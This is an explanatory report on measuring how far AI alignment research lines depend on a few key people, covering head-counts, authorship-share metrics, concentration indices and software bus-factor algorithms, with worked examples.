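# Measuring key-person dependence in alignment research lines

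## What it means for a research line to depend on a few people

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Its researchers pursue dozens of separate lines of work, from reverse-engineering neural networks to the mathematics of idealised agents. In some of these lines, one or two people have produced most of the papers or most of the ideas. If those people change jobs or lose interest, the line may stall.

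Funders and managers of such work have reason to ask in advance which lines are fragile. The available measures come mostly from other fields. Software engineers estimate how many developers a project could lose before it is in serious trouble. Scholars in bibliometrics, the study of science through its publication records, measure how concentrated output, citations and collaboration are among particular people. Most tests of whether such measures predict anything come from software and biomedicine, so how far they apply to alignment has to be argued case by case.

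A research line is a body of work on one question or method that its contributors treat as continuous. People also call it an agenda when it has a stated programme. The lead is the person who contributes most to the line or sets its direction. Often one person does both, but a professor who no longer runs experiments may still decide what the students work on. In that case, anyone who identifies the lead by counting papers will name a student instead of the professor.

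### Concentration and dependence

Concentration is how unevenly a line's past work is spread across people, which can be computed from author lists. Key-person dependence is how much the amount or quality of the line's future work would fall if one or a few named people stopped, allowing for others taking over. Author lists are not enough to compute this, because it concerns something that has not happened.

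Let W1 be the work a line would produce over the next three years if its lead stayed, and W0 the work it would produce if the lead stopped tomorrow and others took over what they could. The line's dependence on the lead, as a share, is (W1 − W0) / W1. We can observe only one of these quantities, W1 if the lead stays or W0 if the lead leaves. The neuroscientist Eve Marder made the same point in *Lost voices* (2015), writing that when scientists die young, we also lose the science they would have done.

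Concentration and dependence can differ greatly. Suppose two research lines each produce ten papers a year. In the first, the lead is an author on eight of the ten but has trained capable colleagues, who manage seven papers a year without help after the lead leaves, so dependence is 30%. In the second, the lead is an author on only two but picks everyone's problems and reads every draft. Without that, the group manages four papers a year, so dependence is 60%. Ranking the lines by the lead's share of papers would put the less dependent one first. Dependence can even be negative, if the lead's presence had been keeping other people out. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) examined this possibility in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying the deaths of eminent life scientists.

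Every indicator of key-person dependence is based on records of past work, so it provides evidence about dependence. Only actual departures can show how strong that evidence is.

### Knowledge, direction, money and credibility

"The line depends on her" can mean at least four things.

A key researcher may know things that nobody else knows, such as why an approach failed or how to get an unreliable experiment to run. Alignment research is vulnerable to losing this knowledge because researchers share many ideas in informal talks, half-public notes and instant messages, as Kirchner, Smith and colleagues described in *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). A successor who reads only the papers will miss those conversations.

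A key person may supply direction by judging which problems deserve attention, and this need not show in a byline. The recent rush into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes internally, is a possible case. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Hendrycks calls the surge "misguided", so this is a critic's explanation, and nobody has measured it. This kind of dependence may also fade. Havemann, Gläser and Heinz argued in *Memetic search for overlapping topics* (2017) that individuals may launch a topic and advocate for it, but its content and fate depend on how other researchers use it. The founder's judgement should therefore matter less once enough other researchers use a method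 for their own purposes.

A research line's funding can also depend on one person, either because a funder trusts a particular researcher or because one grantmaker believes in the line. Alignment has few sources of philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer, which it also funds. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* surveyed papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 and found 2,328 on safety. About one in twenty of these (120) credited Open Philanthropy, while 10 credited the next philanthropic funder. Conference work on safety as a whole would survive the loss of its largest donor, but a small line that pays all its staff from one grant might not survive losing that grant, and the person who approved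 it may not be an author on any paper.

A research line can also depend on a few people for its credibility with outsiders. For years most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", in the words of the AI professor David Krueger, and Transformer credits a handful of established figures, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, with bringing it to mainstream researchers. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a name can matter in finance. Reviewers received a manuscript that a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague had written together, and the experiment varied which name appeared on it. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the little-known author's name. The text was the same throughout, so the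 laureate's name added standing without adding knowledge. The percentages do not transfer to alignment, where much of the work never goes through journal review, but reputation probably still matters to funders, recruits and forum readers.

A person can supply knowledge, money or reputation without supplying the other two. For example, a graduate student may be the only one who can run the code, but have no funding or reputation to contribute. The remedies also differ. Good notes can preserve some knowledge, and a second funder can replace the first, but a person can't transfer their reputation to a successor.

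### Where a line begins and ends

Computing a lead's share of a research line requires deciding which papers belong to it, and a line has no natural boundary. Havemann and colleagues define a topic as a focus on some piece of knowledge, shared by a number of researchers, that shapes how they pose problems, choose methods or interpret data. Topics defined this way can be any size, and they overlap because one paper usually makes several claims that matter to different groups. *Contextualization of topics* (2017) points out that experts can often say what belongs to their own field, but different algorithms, or one algorithm with different settings, return different fields.

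One way to draw the boundary is a curated list, where people who know the field assign papers by hand. This works well for small lines with unusual vocabularies, but it can be circular. If a compiler defines an agenda as whatever a certain person and that person's collaborators do, that person will dominate it by definition. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly list of alignment agendas, groups work into an agenda based on similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", though its *Methodology* notes that the latest edition is less "charisma-based" than the one before. Collecting papers by author can also bias the result, but less severely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had no conference devoted to AI safety to draw on, so they extended an existing set of peer-reviewed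 papers with work from 35 prominent labs and individual researchers. That suited their comparison of AI safety with AI ethics, but a study of concentration that did the same would count the chosen people's work more fully than everyone else's.

Defining a research line by topic similarity doesn't require naming anyone in advance. Software groups papers that have similar texts or are closely linked in other ways. Azoulay and colleagues used intellectual links of this sort to draw the boundaries of biomedical subfields. However, the group may include people who share only a vocabulary.

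The remaining option is to start from a founding text and follow its citations. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) began similarly, with four "seed papers" that had each been cited more than 1,000 times, including the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on training AI systems from human preferences. When the seed is that famous, a citation rule includes thousands of papers that mention it only in passing, and the founders' share shrinks to almost nothing. When the seed is obscure, the rule leaves out people who reached the same question independently and don't cite it, so the line looks more dependent on its founder than it is. *Bio-inspired Methods for Dynamic Network Analysis in Science Mapping* (2011) compares the choice between citation and similarity to defining a species by descent or by appearance, and notes that the two tend to give different results on the same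 set of papers.

Counts differ widely even for the field as a whole. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 215 safety papers at its three conferences from 2019 to 2023. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which applied a trained classifier and a deliberately broad definition to a much larger collection of articles, found about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Someone with twenty papers in both sets would account for 9% of the first and 0.04% of the second. Much of the difference comes from which sources each count covers. For 2025, the three-conference count is 744, while *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 1,282 across a wider set of venues. As shares of all accepted papers, the two results are close, at 6.1% and 6.4%, so the extra venues probably explain most of the gap. Older and better-indexed fields have the same problem. *Coping with the delineation of emerging fields* (Muñoz-Écija,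 Vargas-Quesada and Chinchilla Rodríguez, 2019) used one search strategy for nanotechnology over the years 2008 to 2015 and found 902,082 items in Scopus and 711,464 in Web of Science.

### Work outside the indexes

Databases like those two cover journals and conference proceedings, but much alignment research has never appeared in either. The best evidence dates from March 2022, when Kirchner and colleagues gathered everything they could find on alignment, in whatever form. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site for researchers, compared with 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv. They also found 1,326 entries on blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki pages, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 manuscripts from outside arXiv and 23 books.

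The hand-built list of 707 papers was too short. The researchers suspected that it missed recent work because its preprint count fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept rising. They trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 from other papers that the 707 cited, ran it over arXiv's AI section, and kept every paper that scored above a threshold chosen partly by inspection. This added 4,621 papers and raised the number of preprints from a third of the number of forum posts to more than twice that number. Some of the additions surely do not belong, because the classifier was only fairly good. Given one alignment paper and one of the other cited papers, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four.

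The forum and arXiv also differ in subject matter. Kirchner and colleagues sorted the forum posts and the original preprints into five clusters by text similarity, and found theoretical work mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. The cluster they labelled "alignment foundations", which covers attempts to formalize the field's basic concepts, held 988 articles. Stuart Armstrong was an author on 154 of them, Scott Garrabrant on 95 and Abram Demski on 94. An indicator of key-person dependence should detect this kind of concentration, but an index of conference papers would miss nearly all of it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 27 papers on agent foundations, a close though narrower category, in eight years of proceedings.

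The forum counts call for some caution. Until 2019, not all users could list several authors on a post, so some early joint work probably carries a single name and looks more concentrated than it was. A cluster is also not the same as a research line, because posts with similar wording do not necessarily share a method or agenda, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. The choice of five clusters was partly a matter of taste, and Armstrong ranks among the five most prolific authors in four of the five clusters.

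The number of safety papers at the same three conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, so the 2022 proportions no longer describe the field. The gap has not closed, though. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* excludes workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which it calls a large part of safety work.

### The ten-paper line

The ten-paper line is an invented example, used because the boundaries of real research lines are disputed. It consists of the ten papers below, by six authors, with L as the lead. The numbers are only labels.

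| Paper | Authors |
|---|---|
| 1 | L |
| 2 | L |
| 3 | L, P |
| 4 | L, P |
| 5 | L, Q |
| 6 | L, P, Q |
| 7 | L, R |
| 8 | L, Q |
| 9 | P, Q |
| 10 | S, T |

P and Q wrote paper 9 without L. Whether they could keep the line going without L depends on what they know, what they want to work on and who would pay them, and the table doesn't cover any of that.

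## How many people work on each line, and how much comes from the lead

The simplest way to look for fragile research lines is to count the people working on each one. If a line has only one researcher, nobody else on it can take over if that person leaves. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one person employed full time, so two people who each give a line half their week count as one FTE.

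### Head-counts

Arb Research gives FTE estimates for most of the roughly 70 agendas in its 2025 review. The compilers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. According to *Methodology*, they collected more than 3,000 links from preprint searches, forums, newsletters and Twitter. A language model discarded links that looked irrelevant and assigned the rest to agendas, and the compilers then checked and reclassified these by hand. The final review includes about 800 links. The compilers sent the whole draft to ten friends in the field and asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew.

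Staffing estimates vary widely. Sparse coding, which tries to break a neural network's internal activity into separately meaningful features, has an estimated 50–100 FTEs and 44 listed papers. The learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for one agent to be aligned with another, has 3 FTEs. Brainlike-AGI safety, which studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts in the hope of building something similar into AI, has 1–5 FTEs, and Steve Byrnes is the only person listed. Tiling agents, which studies how an AI system could modify itself without losing its goals, has 1–10 FTEs, and Abram Demski is the only person listed. Eight of the nine theory agendas have an estimate, and none of the eight exceeds 10 FTEs.

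The ranges are widest, relative to their size, where precision matters most. "1–10" covers both a lone researcher and a team that could lose a member and carry on. The eight theory estimates add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs, and that total counts some people twice, since John Wentworth appears under two of the eight agendas.

Readers have also found errors. For the 2024 edition, the compilers spent only about an hour on each entry. They estimated that Alex Altair's agent foundations project had 1–10 FTEs, and Altair replied that the average over the year was 2. They also left out Byrnes's work at first, and added it after Byrnes mentioned the gap. When a line has only one person, overlooking that person removes the whole line from the list. AE Studio, a company that looks for neglected approaches to alignment, found that its three outputs listed in the 2025 edition had working links but titles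 that did not exist. The titles probably came from the language models that the compilers used to extract details from web pages. The review also has at least one wrong author, which, unlike a wrong title, would affect a head-count. It credits a paper on inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it behaves better afterwards) to Nevan Wichers and others in one entry and to Said Boulite and others in another.

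Technical AI safety had about 600 FTEs according to a September 2025 count, which covered 70 organisations and research groups and estimated staff numbers mostly from their websites. Twenty-one of the 70 have three FTEs or fewer. They make up 30% of the list but only 7% of the staff, so a funder who looked at where most people work would see a few large employers and could miss the many groups that one resignation could cripple.

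The September count lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. It gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 FTEs, but a member of the center put the true figure at about 18 and pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. The count also conflicts with Arb Research's estimate that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on iterative alignment alone, the routine work of adjusting models' behaviour through training. Post-training teams at most AI labs do this work, and the count must leave out most of these people, since it gives Anthropic 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15.

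The number of technical FTEs had been growing by about 21% a year. Growth at that rate from the 2025 figure would give roughly 750 by September 2026. This extrapolation is probably low, because the same author's 2022 model predicted 484 FTEs for 2025, 22% below the number found.

For the smallest lines, the two sources roughly agree. The September count lists 1 FTE for Byrnes and 2 for CORAL, the organisation where Vanessa Kosoy leads research on the learning-theoretic agenda. Arb Research lists 3 for that agenda as a whole. On either figure, one full-time departure would remove a third to a half of the agenda's workforce. A head-count doesn't measure how the work is divided, so the person who left could have been doing a third of it or nearly all of it.

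### The lead's share of the papers

Author lists give some idea of who did the work. A person's presence share is the fraction of a line's papers that list them as an author. In the ten-paper line, L is an author on papers 1 to 8, so L's share is 80%. P and Q have 40% each. The six authors' shares add up to 190% because a joint paper counts in full for each of its authors.

Fractional credit avoids this double counting. Each paper carries one unit of credit, which its authors divide equally. L gets 1 unit for each of the two solo papers, ½ for each of the five papers with one coauthor, and ⅓ for paper 6:

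2 × 1 + 5 × ½ + ⅓ = 4.83 units

The line has ten units of credit, so L has 48%. P and Q each have half the credit for three papers and a third for paper 6, which comes to 1.83 units, or 18%.

L can have an 80% presence share in a line but only 48% of the fractional credit because the two measure different things. Presence share is a kind of worst case, because the line would have lost 80% of its papers only if no paper with L's name on it would have existed without L. Fractional credit is a guess at how much of the labour was L's, assuming that coauthors always do equal amounts.

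Unlike the previous two measures, the dominance factor depends on author order. It is the share of a person's multi-author papers on which that person is first author. The full results below assume that the names in the ten-paper line are in the same order as on the papers.

| Author | Papers | Presence share | Fractional credit | First on multi-author papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 8 | 80% | 4.83 | 6 of 6 |
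| P | 4 | 40% | 1.83 | 1 of 4 |
| Q | 4 | 40% | 1.83 | 0 of 4 |
| R | 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 0 of 1 |
| S | 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 1 of 1 |
| T | 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 0 of 1 |

L and S both have a dominance factor of 100%, but S's is based on a single paper. The measure also excludes L's two solo papers, which are the clearest evidence that L can do this work alone.

The dominance factor is more informative with a larger body of work, though it and the publication count can still point to different people as the one a field depends on. *Scientometric analysis and knowledge mapping of literature-based discovery (1986–2020)* (Kastrin and Hristovski, 2020) covers 409 publications by 802 authors in a field that uses software to find unnoticed connections between published results. Thomas Rindflesch had the most publications, with 37, but was first author on only one. Ronald Kostoff had 23, was first author on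 12, and had the highest dominance factor. Don Swanson, who started the field in 1986, led on neither measure and came fifth by number of publications, with 20.

In machine learning papers, the first author is usually the person who ran the experiments, often a student, and the last author is usually the senior researcher. In empirical alignment work, a high dominance factor is therefore more likely to identify someone whose hands-on knowledge would be missed than someone who sets the direction.

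### Concentration across all the authors

The measures so far describe one person at a time. To compare whole lines, we need a single number for how unevenly the work is spread, and the best-known candidate is the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when everyone contributes equally and rises as a few people contribute most. One way to compute it is to add up the differences in paper count between every pair of authors, then divide by the number of authors times the sum of all their counts.

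In the ten-paper line, the counts are 8 for L, 4 each for P and Q, and 1 each for R, S and T, for a total of 19. L is ahead of P and Q by 4 each, which adds up to 8, and ahead of R, S and T by 7 each, which adds up to 21. P and Q are each ahead of R, S and T by 3, which adds up to 18. The other pairs are tied. The differences total 47, so the Gini coefficient is 47 / (6 × 19) = 0.41.

The Gini coefficient has a serious flaw as a guide to key-person dependence: it gives a line that depends entirely on one person the same score as a perfectly equal one. If one person writes every paper in a line, the coefficient is 0, just as it is when a hundred people write one paper each. This hardly matters in a large biomedical community, where nobody works alone and where researchers have compared centralisation with how well findings replicate, but it matters a good deal in alignment, where some lines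 have one or two contributors.

The effective number of authors doesn't have this flaw. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares of credit, and it gives the number of equal contributors that would produce the same concentration. A line with one author scores 1, and a line with a hundred equal authors scores 100. For the ten-paper line, the shares of fractional credit are 0.483 for L, 0.183 for P and for Q, and 0.05 for R, S and T:

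0.483² + 2 × 0.183² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.308

1 / 0.308 = 3.2

Six people wrote the papers, but the credit is as concentrated as it would be if about three people shared it equally. Squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the largest ones, which is what we want here, and L alone accounts for three-quarters of the sum of the squares.

### Two alignment lines

Arb Research counts six outputs for the learning-theoretic agenda in its 2025 review. Kosoy wrote *Ambiguous Online Learning* alone and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* with Alexander Appel. Brittany Gelb wrote an introductory piece, Marcus Ogren wrote a paper on infra-Bayesian physicalism (part of the agenda's technical framework), and Abram Demski and a forum user called Ruby are credited with a page that collects forum posts on infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy is an author of two of these five, so the presence share over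 all six is 2/6 (33%) or 3/6 (50%), depending on whether Kosoy is also an author of the sixth.

The forum page is an index, and it is doubtful whether it should count as research. Leaving it out makes the share 2/5 or 3/5, a change of up to ten percentage points. Kosoy's dominance factor on these outputs is lower than anyone who knows the agenda would expect. Appel is listed first on the joint paper, so the factor is 0 out of 1 unless the remaining output changes it. Mathematicians often list authors alphabetically, which may be why Appel comes before Kosoy.

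Researchers working on emergent misalignment study why training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in general. Arb Research's review lists 17 outputs for this line and estimates 10–50 FTEs. Ten of the 17 entries give only the first author followed by "et al.", and no name appears more than twice. Jan Betley and Edward Turner are each named on two outputs, so the top presence share is at least 2/17, or 12%. But Betley could also be an unnamed author on nine others, which would bring his total to 11/17, or 65%. The review's entries are therefore consistent with either a broad community or a line with a dominant lead.

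Full author lists narrow this down and show whom the review's entries leave out. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues), the paper that started the line, has eight authors. Betley, Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke contributed equally, but the review's entry names only Betley. Owain Evans, listed last, is among the people Arb Research names for the agenda, but he appears in none of the 17 entries because "et al." cuts off the end of the author list, where senior researchers tend to be. Another entry credits Turner and others with showing that it is hard to train a model to misbehave only narrowly. The slides for a talk on that work, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025), list Anna Soligo first and add Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda. With these two lists filled in, Tan and Soligo join Betley and Turner on two outputs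 each. Filling in the remaining eight lists could still put someone well ahead.

The learning-theoretic agenda may well depend on its lead more than emergent misalignment does, and the head-counts support this. The presence shares alone don't establish it, because their ranges overlap.

Such a list covers a single year, so it can't show whether a lead's share is rising or falling. There has also been little time to see whether a line as young as emergent misalignment can continue after people leave it. The list is a selection, headed "some outputs", and according to *Methodology*, leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence about their relevance. The compilers searched arXiv for a few key phrases but also collected every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers, so those researchers' apparent shares are probably too high.

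In two more of Arb Research's entries, the people named for the line are a poor match for the names on its outputs. Byrnes is the only name given for brainlike-AGI safety, but at least three of its six outputs are by other people, so Byrnes's presence share is at most 50%. The outputs by others look like related work that the compilers filed under the nearest heading, so this share doesn't imply that half the line would survive Byrnes's departure. In agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, Cole Wyeth is an author on at least four of the ten outputs, more than anyone else whose name is visible, but is not among the eight people named for the agenda.

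### What distorts the shares

Small samples are the biggest problem. Suppose a line's six outputs are a random draw from all the work it might have produced in the year. If Kosoy is on two of them, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying presence share runs from about 10% to 70%. For Stuart Armstrong's 154 of the 988 articles in the older alignment foundations cluster, the same calculation gives 13% to 18%. Curated lists are not random draws, so the real uncertainty is larger in both cases.

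Small samples also make lines look more concentrated than they are, because whoever has the most papers in the sample is treated as the lead, even if that is due to chance. In a line of six papers, the top author has a presence share of at least 17%. If a line has 20 equally productive people who only write alone, each has a true share of 5%. But in a sample of six of their papers, there is a 56% chance that somebody wrote at least two, which would make the line appear to have a lead with at least a third of the output. The effective number of authors has the same bias, since six solo papers can never yield more than 6, however many people are in the line.

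Courtesy authorship is harder to correct for, because the record doesn't show it. Some people are listed as authors because they run the group or obtained the money, though they had little to do with the paper. If L's name on papers 5, 7 and 8 were a courtesy, L's true presence share would be 50% instead of 80%, and L's share of the credit would fall from 48% to 33%, with Q close behind at 28%. Presence share can also be too low, when someone supplies the central idea but declines to be an author.

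Long author lists, which are common at large AI companies, affect some measures much more than others. Suppose L and 29 colleagues who are new to the ten-paper line publish an eleventh paper in it. L's presence share rises slightly, from 80% to 82%, while L's share of the credit falls from 48% to 44%. The effective number of authors rises from 3.2 to 3.9, and the Gini coefficient drops from 0.41 to 0.27 because 29 more people now have exactly one paper each. These measures can change even if the line depends on L as much as before. Some companies also publish under a team's name. Anthropic's outputs in the review include items credited to its "Alignment Science Team" and its "Safeguards Research Team", and nobody can compute individual shares from those credits.

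Alignment researchers often post on forums under a username and publish papers under their own name, so one person can be counted as several. In the agent foundations entry, one item is by "Alex_Altair" and another by "Alex Altair", and a program that compared names letter by letter would count two authors with one output each. An analyst can easily fix this case by hand, but others require knowing who is behind a username that looks nothing like the person's name. Every missed match makes the line look less concentrated than it is.

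Counting a forum post as equal to a paper can distort the ranking. Betley gets ⅛ of a unit of credit for the original emergent misalignment paper and ½ for a list of open problems written with Tan, a total of 0.625. Four other people in the same list each wrote one item alone, some of them forum posts, and each gets a full unit. On these items, all four therefore rank above Betley, the first author of the paper that gave the line its subject. Excluding posts would not help much, because it would remove most of the work in the theoretical lines. An analyst could weight items by length, citations or readers' votes, but the ranking would then depend on the choice of weights. It seems better to report papers and posts separately and see whether the same person leads in both.

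### Removing the closest collaborator

A rather different approach is to delete someone from the record and see how much is left. Brito, Silva and Amancio (2021), in *Analyzing the influence of prolific collaborations on authors productivity and visibility*, did this for 2.6 million researchers, using publications from 1950 to 2020. They included only people with at least 10 papers and 200 citations, and they dropped every paper with more than 10 authors. For each researcher A and coauthor B, they computed

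w(A, B) = citations to papers by A and B together / all citations to A's papers

The coauthor with the highest value is A's top collaborator. Brito and colleagues then removed all the papers A wrote with that person and recomputed A's citations and rank among other researchers. They also repeated the analysis using the number of papers instead of citations.

In computer science, the top collaborator was on 36% of the median researcher's papers and accounted for 58% of the citations. In mathematics the figures were 23% and 43%. They were lowest in history, at 6% and 18%, and highest in chemistry and materials science, where a single colleague was on nearly half of the papers and accounted for about two-thirds of the citations. Researchers' career age explained little of this, so the pattern is not just due to young people publishing with their supervisors. Brito and colleagues are inconsistent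 about the most highly cited researchers. In their introduction they write that these researchers depend little on top collaborators in any field, but in their results they describe large losses for some of them, including researchers in medicine with more than 4,000 citations who shared over 3,000 with one colleague.

The measure is asymmetric, which is its main attraction for studying key people. On the ten-paper line, L is on three of P's four papers, so P would lose 75% of them if L were removed. P is on three of L's eight, so L would lose 38% if P were removed. Q's figures are the same as P's, and R would lose every paper if L were removed. Presence share shows that L is on most of the papers, and the removal test adds that the obvious successors have done most of their work with L. Only paper 9 shows what P and Q can do without L.

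The computer science figures come from the nearest large field to alignment, and they suggest that it is normal for a researcher to have written a third of their papers with one colleague. A funder who finds such a pair in an alignment line shouldn't be alarmed by that alone. However, the figures describe individual careers, not research lines, and the cut-off at 10 authors excludes many papers from large AI companies. Small theoretical lines may lie far from the median, and nobody has run the test on them.

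The larger problem is that deleting a person's papers doesn't show what would happen if the person left. The calculation assumes that none of the joint papers would have existed in any form, that the remaining coauthor would have done nothing else with the time, and that nobody would have taken the person's place. All three assumptions raise the estimate. The calculation also ignores that the remaining papers may have relied on the absent collaborator's advice, code or funding, which lowers it. For most pairs of coauthors, the assumptions probably have the stronger effect, which would make the result a rough upper limit on the loss from a departure. For a lead who works mainly through other people's papers, the estimate could be far too low.

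## Bus-factor estimates, from software to research

The bus factor, also called the truck factor, is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble. It applies to a whole project the same idea as deleting a collaborator's papers from the record, which tests one person at a time.

Programmers worried about key-person dependence long before anyone tried to compute it. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the Python mailing list to imagine reading that Guido van Rossum, the programming language's creator, had unexpectedly died. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on van Rossum.

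### How the algorithm works

*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) retells this story and presents an algorithm that needs only a project's version history, the log of who changed which file and when. The algorithm first lists the project's source files, leaving out documentation, images and code from other projects. It then merges duplicate identities, treating accounts as one developer if they share an email address or if their names differ by a single character. The second rule would have merged "Alex_Altair" and "Alex Altair" in Arb Research's agent foundations entry.

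Next, the algorithm gives every developer who has worked on a file an authorship score for it:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number that everyone else has made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Avelino and colleagues took the weights from earlier experiments on other software and set the thresholds after checking 120 files by hand.

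The last step simulates departures. The algorithm removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then calculates what share of the files still have an author. It repeats this with the next most prolific author until the share falls below half. The bus factor is the number of people removed.

The score strongly favours a file's creator, because creating the file counts as much as 6.7 later changes. Suppose A creates a file, which also counts as one change, and never edits it again, while B changes it 11 times. A scores 3.76 and B scores 4.87, so A has 77% of B's score and still counts as an author. A stops counting as an author only after B's twelfth change.

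### What developers thought of the estimates

Avelino and colleagues ran the algorithm on 133 popular GitHub projects. The median bus factor was 2. Forty-five projects had a bus factor of 1, and another 42 had a bus factor of 2. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57.

The estimates can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, had a bus factor of 250 when the analysis included its thousands of installation recipes, because many outsiders contribute them. Without the recipes, its bus factor was 2.

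To check the results, Avelino and colleagues posted questions on the projects' public discussion pages and received usable replies from 62 projects. Developers in 49 of these (84%, excluding unclear replies) agreed at least partly that the algorithm had found the main developers. Developers in only 30 (53%, again excluding unclear replies) agreed even partly that the project would be in trouble without those people, and those in 27 disagreed.

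Developers from 21 of the 27 projects that disagreed on the second question explained that other people could take over. So the algorithm measures concentration fairly well but dependence much less well, because dependence also varies with whether there are successors. The replies are also only opinions about a hypothetical event. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) later used the same algorithm to find projects that had actually lost their key developers.

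Some of the mistakes about who the main developers were came from the weight the estimates gave to creating files. In six projects, developers objected that the people on the list had handed over to others. In another project, a developer who partly agreed with the list wrote that the analysis favoured "capital (existing files) rather than activity (current commits)". A commit is a recorded change to the code. An estimate for a research line could be wrong in the same way if the founder wrote the early papers and then moved on.

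### Rival algorithms

Other algorithms differ mainly in whom they count as knowing a file. The earliest, by Zazworka and colleagues, counts everyone who has ever edited it. One by Cosentino and colleagues uses each person's share of the changes. One by Rigby and colleagues assigns each line to whoever last changed it, and treats a file as abandoned once at least 90% of its lines belong to people who have left.

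*A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors* (Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira, 2017) compared three of these algorithms with developers' own answers for 35 projects. Avelino's algorithm matched the developers' answers exactly for 71% of the projects, Cosentino's for 69% and Rigby's for 34%. Rigby's did badly largely because it tests only 1,000 random groups of people for each group size. A project with 230 contributors has more than 113 million possible groups of four, so a random sample can easily miss the four who matter.

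The 71% figure overstates the accuracy of Avelino's algorithm. Twenty of the 35 answers it was scored against were its own earlier estimates, which developers had confirmed, so it was almost certain to match them. Assuming it matched all 20, it was right on only about 5 of the other 15. Those 15 were an unusually hard test, though, because seven were projects whose developers had corrected the algorithm's estimates. Ferreira and colleagues also tried other stopping points and found that 50% of files worked best, but this result is partly circular because the confirmed estimates came from a run that used 50%.

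All the algorithms were less accurate on projects with higher bus factors. Avelino's algorithm was right for all 20 projects with a bus factor of 1 but for only 4 of the 13 with a bus factor between 2 and 5. If this carried over to alignment, an estimate of 1 would be more trustworthy than an estimate of 3.

The bus-factor evidence closest to research comes from scientific software. In *Guiding Effort Allocation in Open-Source Software Projects Using Bus Factor Analysis*, Lisan and Norris (2024) applied versions of Cosentino's and Rigby's algorithms to five projects that scientists use for large computations. They also asked the principal developers, four of whom replied, how many key developers each project had and how many it could lose in the worst case and still continue successfully.

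| Project | Key developers | Could lose | Estimated bus factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypre | 17 | 3 | 5, 10, 12, 29 |
| NWChem | 4 | 2 | 7, 13, 13 |
| PETSc | 7 | 4 | 28, 32 |
| LAMMPS | 4 | no answer | 23, 24 |

Lisan and Norris judged accuracy by the number of key developers, so for Hypre the best estimate was 12, which came from measuring how much each change altered the text. The number of people a project could lose seems a better standard, because it is much closer to the definition of a bus factor. If Hypre could lose three people and carry on, trouble would start with the fourth, and the closest estimate would be 5, from simple counts of changes. This may be luck, since Lisan and Norris found that the tool behind it did not follow its own published cut-offs. More worryingly, every estimate for the three projects with an answer is too high by the second standard, so a manager who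 relied on them would think the projects safer than they are.

### Knowledge that never reaches the log

An algorithm that uses only the version history could miss a senior engineer who writes little code but reviews everyone else's. Ferreira and colleagues found a similar case in Symfony, a toolkit for building websites, where one of the 15 key developers ranked only 22nd by number of commits but was well known for drawing the community into discussions of proposed changes. A professor who picks a research line's problems and reads every draft could be missed in much the same way.

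Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues (2022), in *Bus Factor In Practice*, asked 269 people who work in software to rank the ways teams create and share knowledge. An activity would score 1 if everyone ranked it first and 0.5 if everyone ranked it second. Commits scored highest (0.56), followed by code reviews (0.40), discussions of reported problems (0.32), test cases (0.30), documentation (0.27), online meetings (0.21) and direct messages (0.14). The respondents therefore regarded version history as the best single source, but far from a complete one.

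The researchers then built an algorithm that also gives credit for reviewing code and attending meetings, and reduces all credit over time. They tested it on 13 projects at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Its estimates differed from the engineers' own by 5.46 people on average, compared with 5.80 for Avelino's algorithm. Errors that large would make either algorithm useless for a small team, although the engineers disagreed widely about the larger projects.

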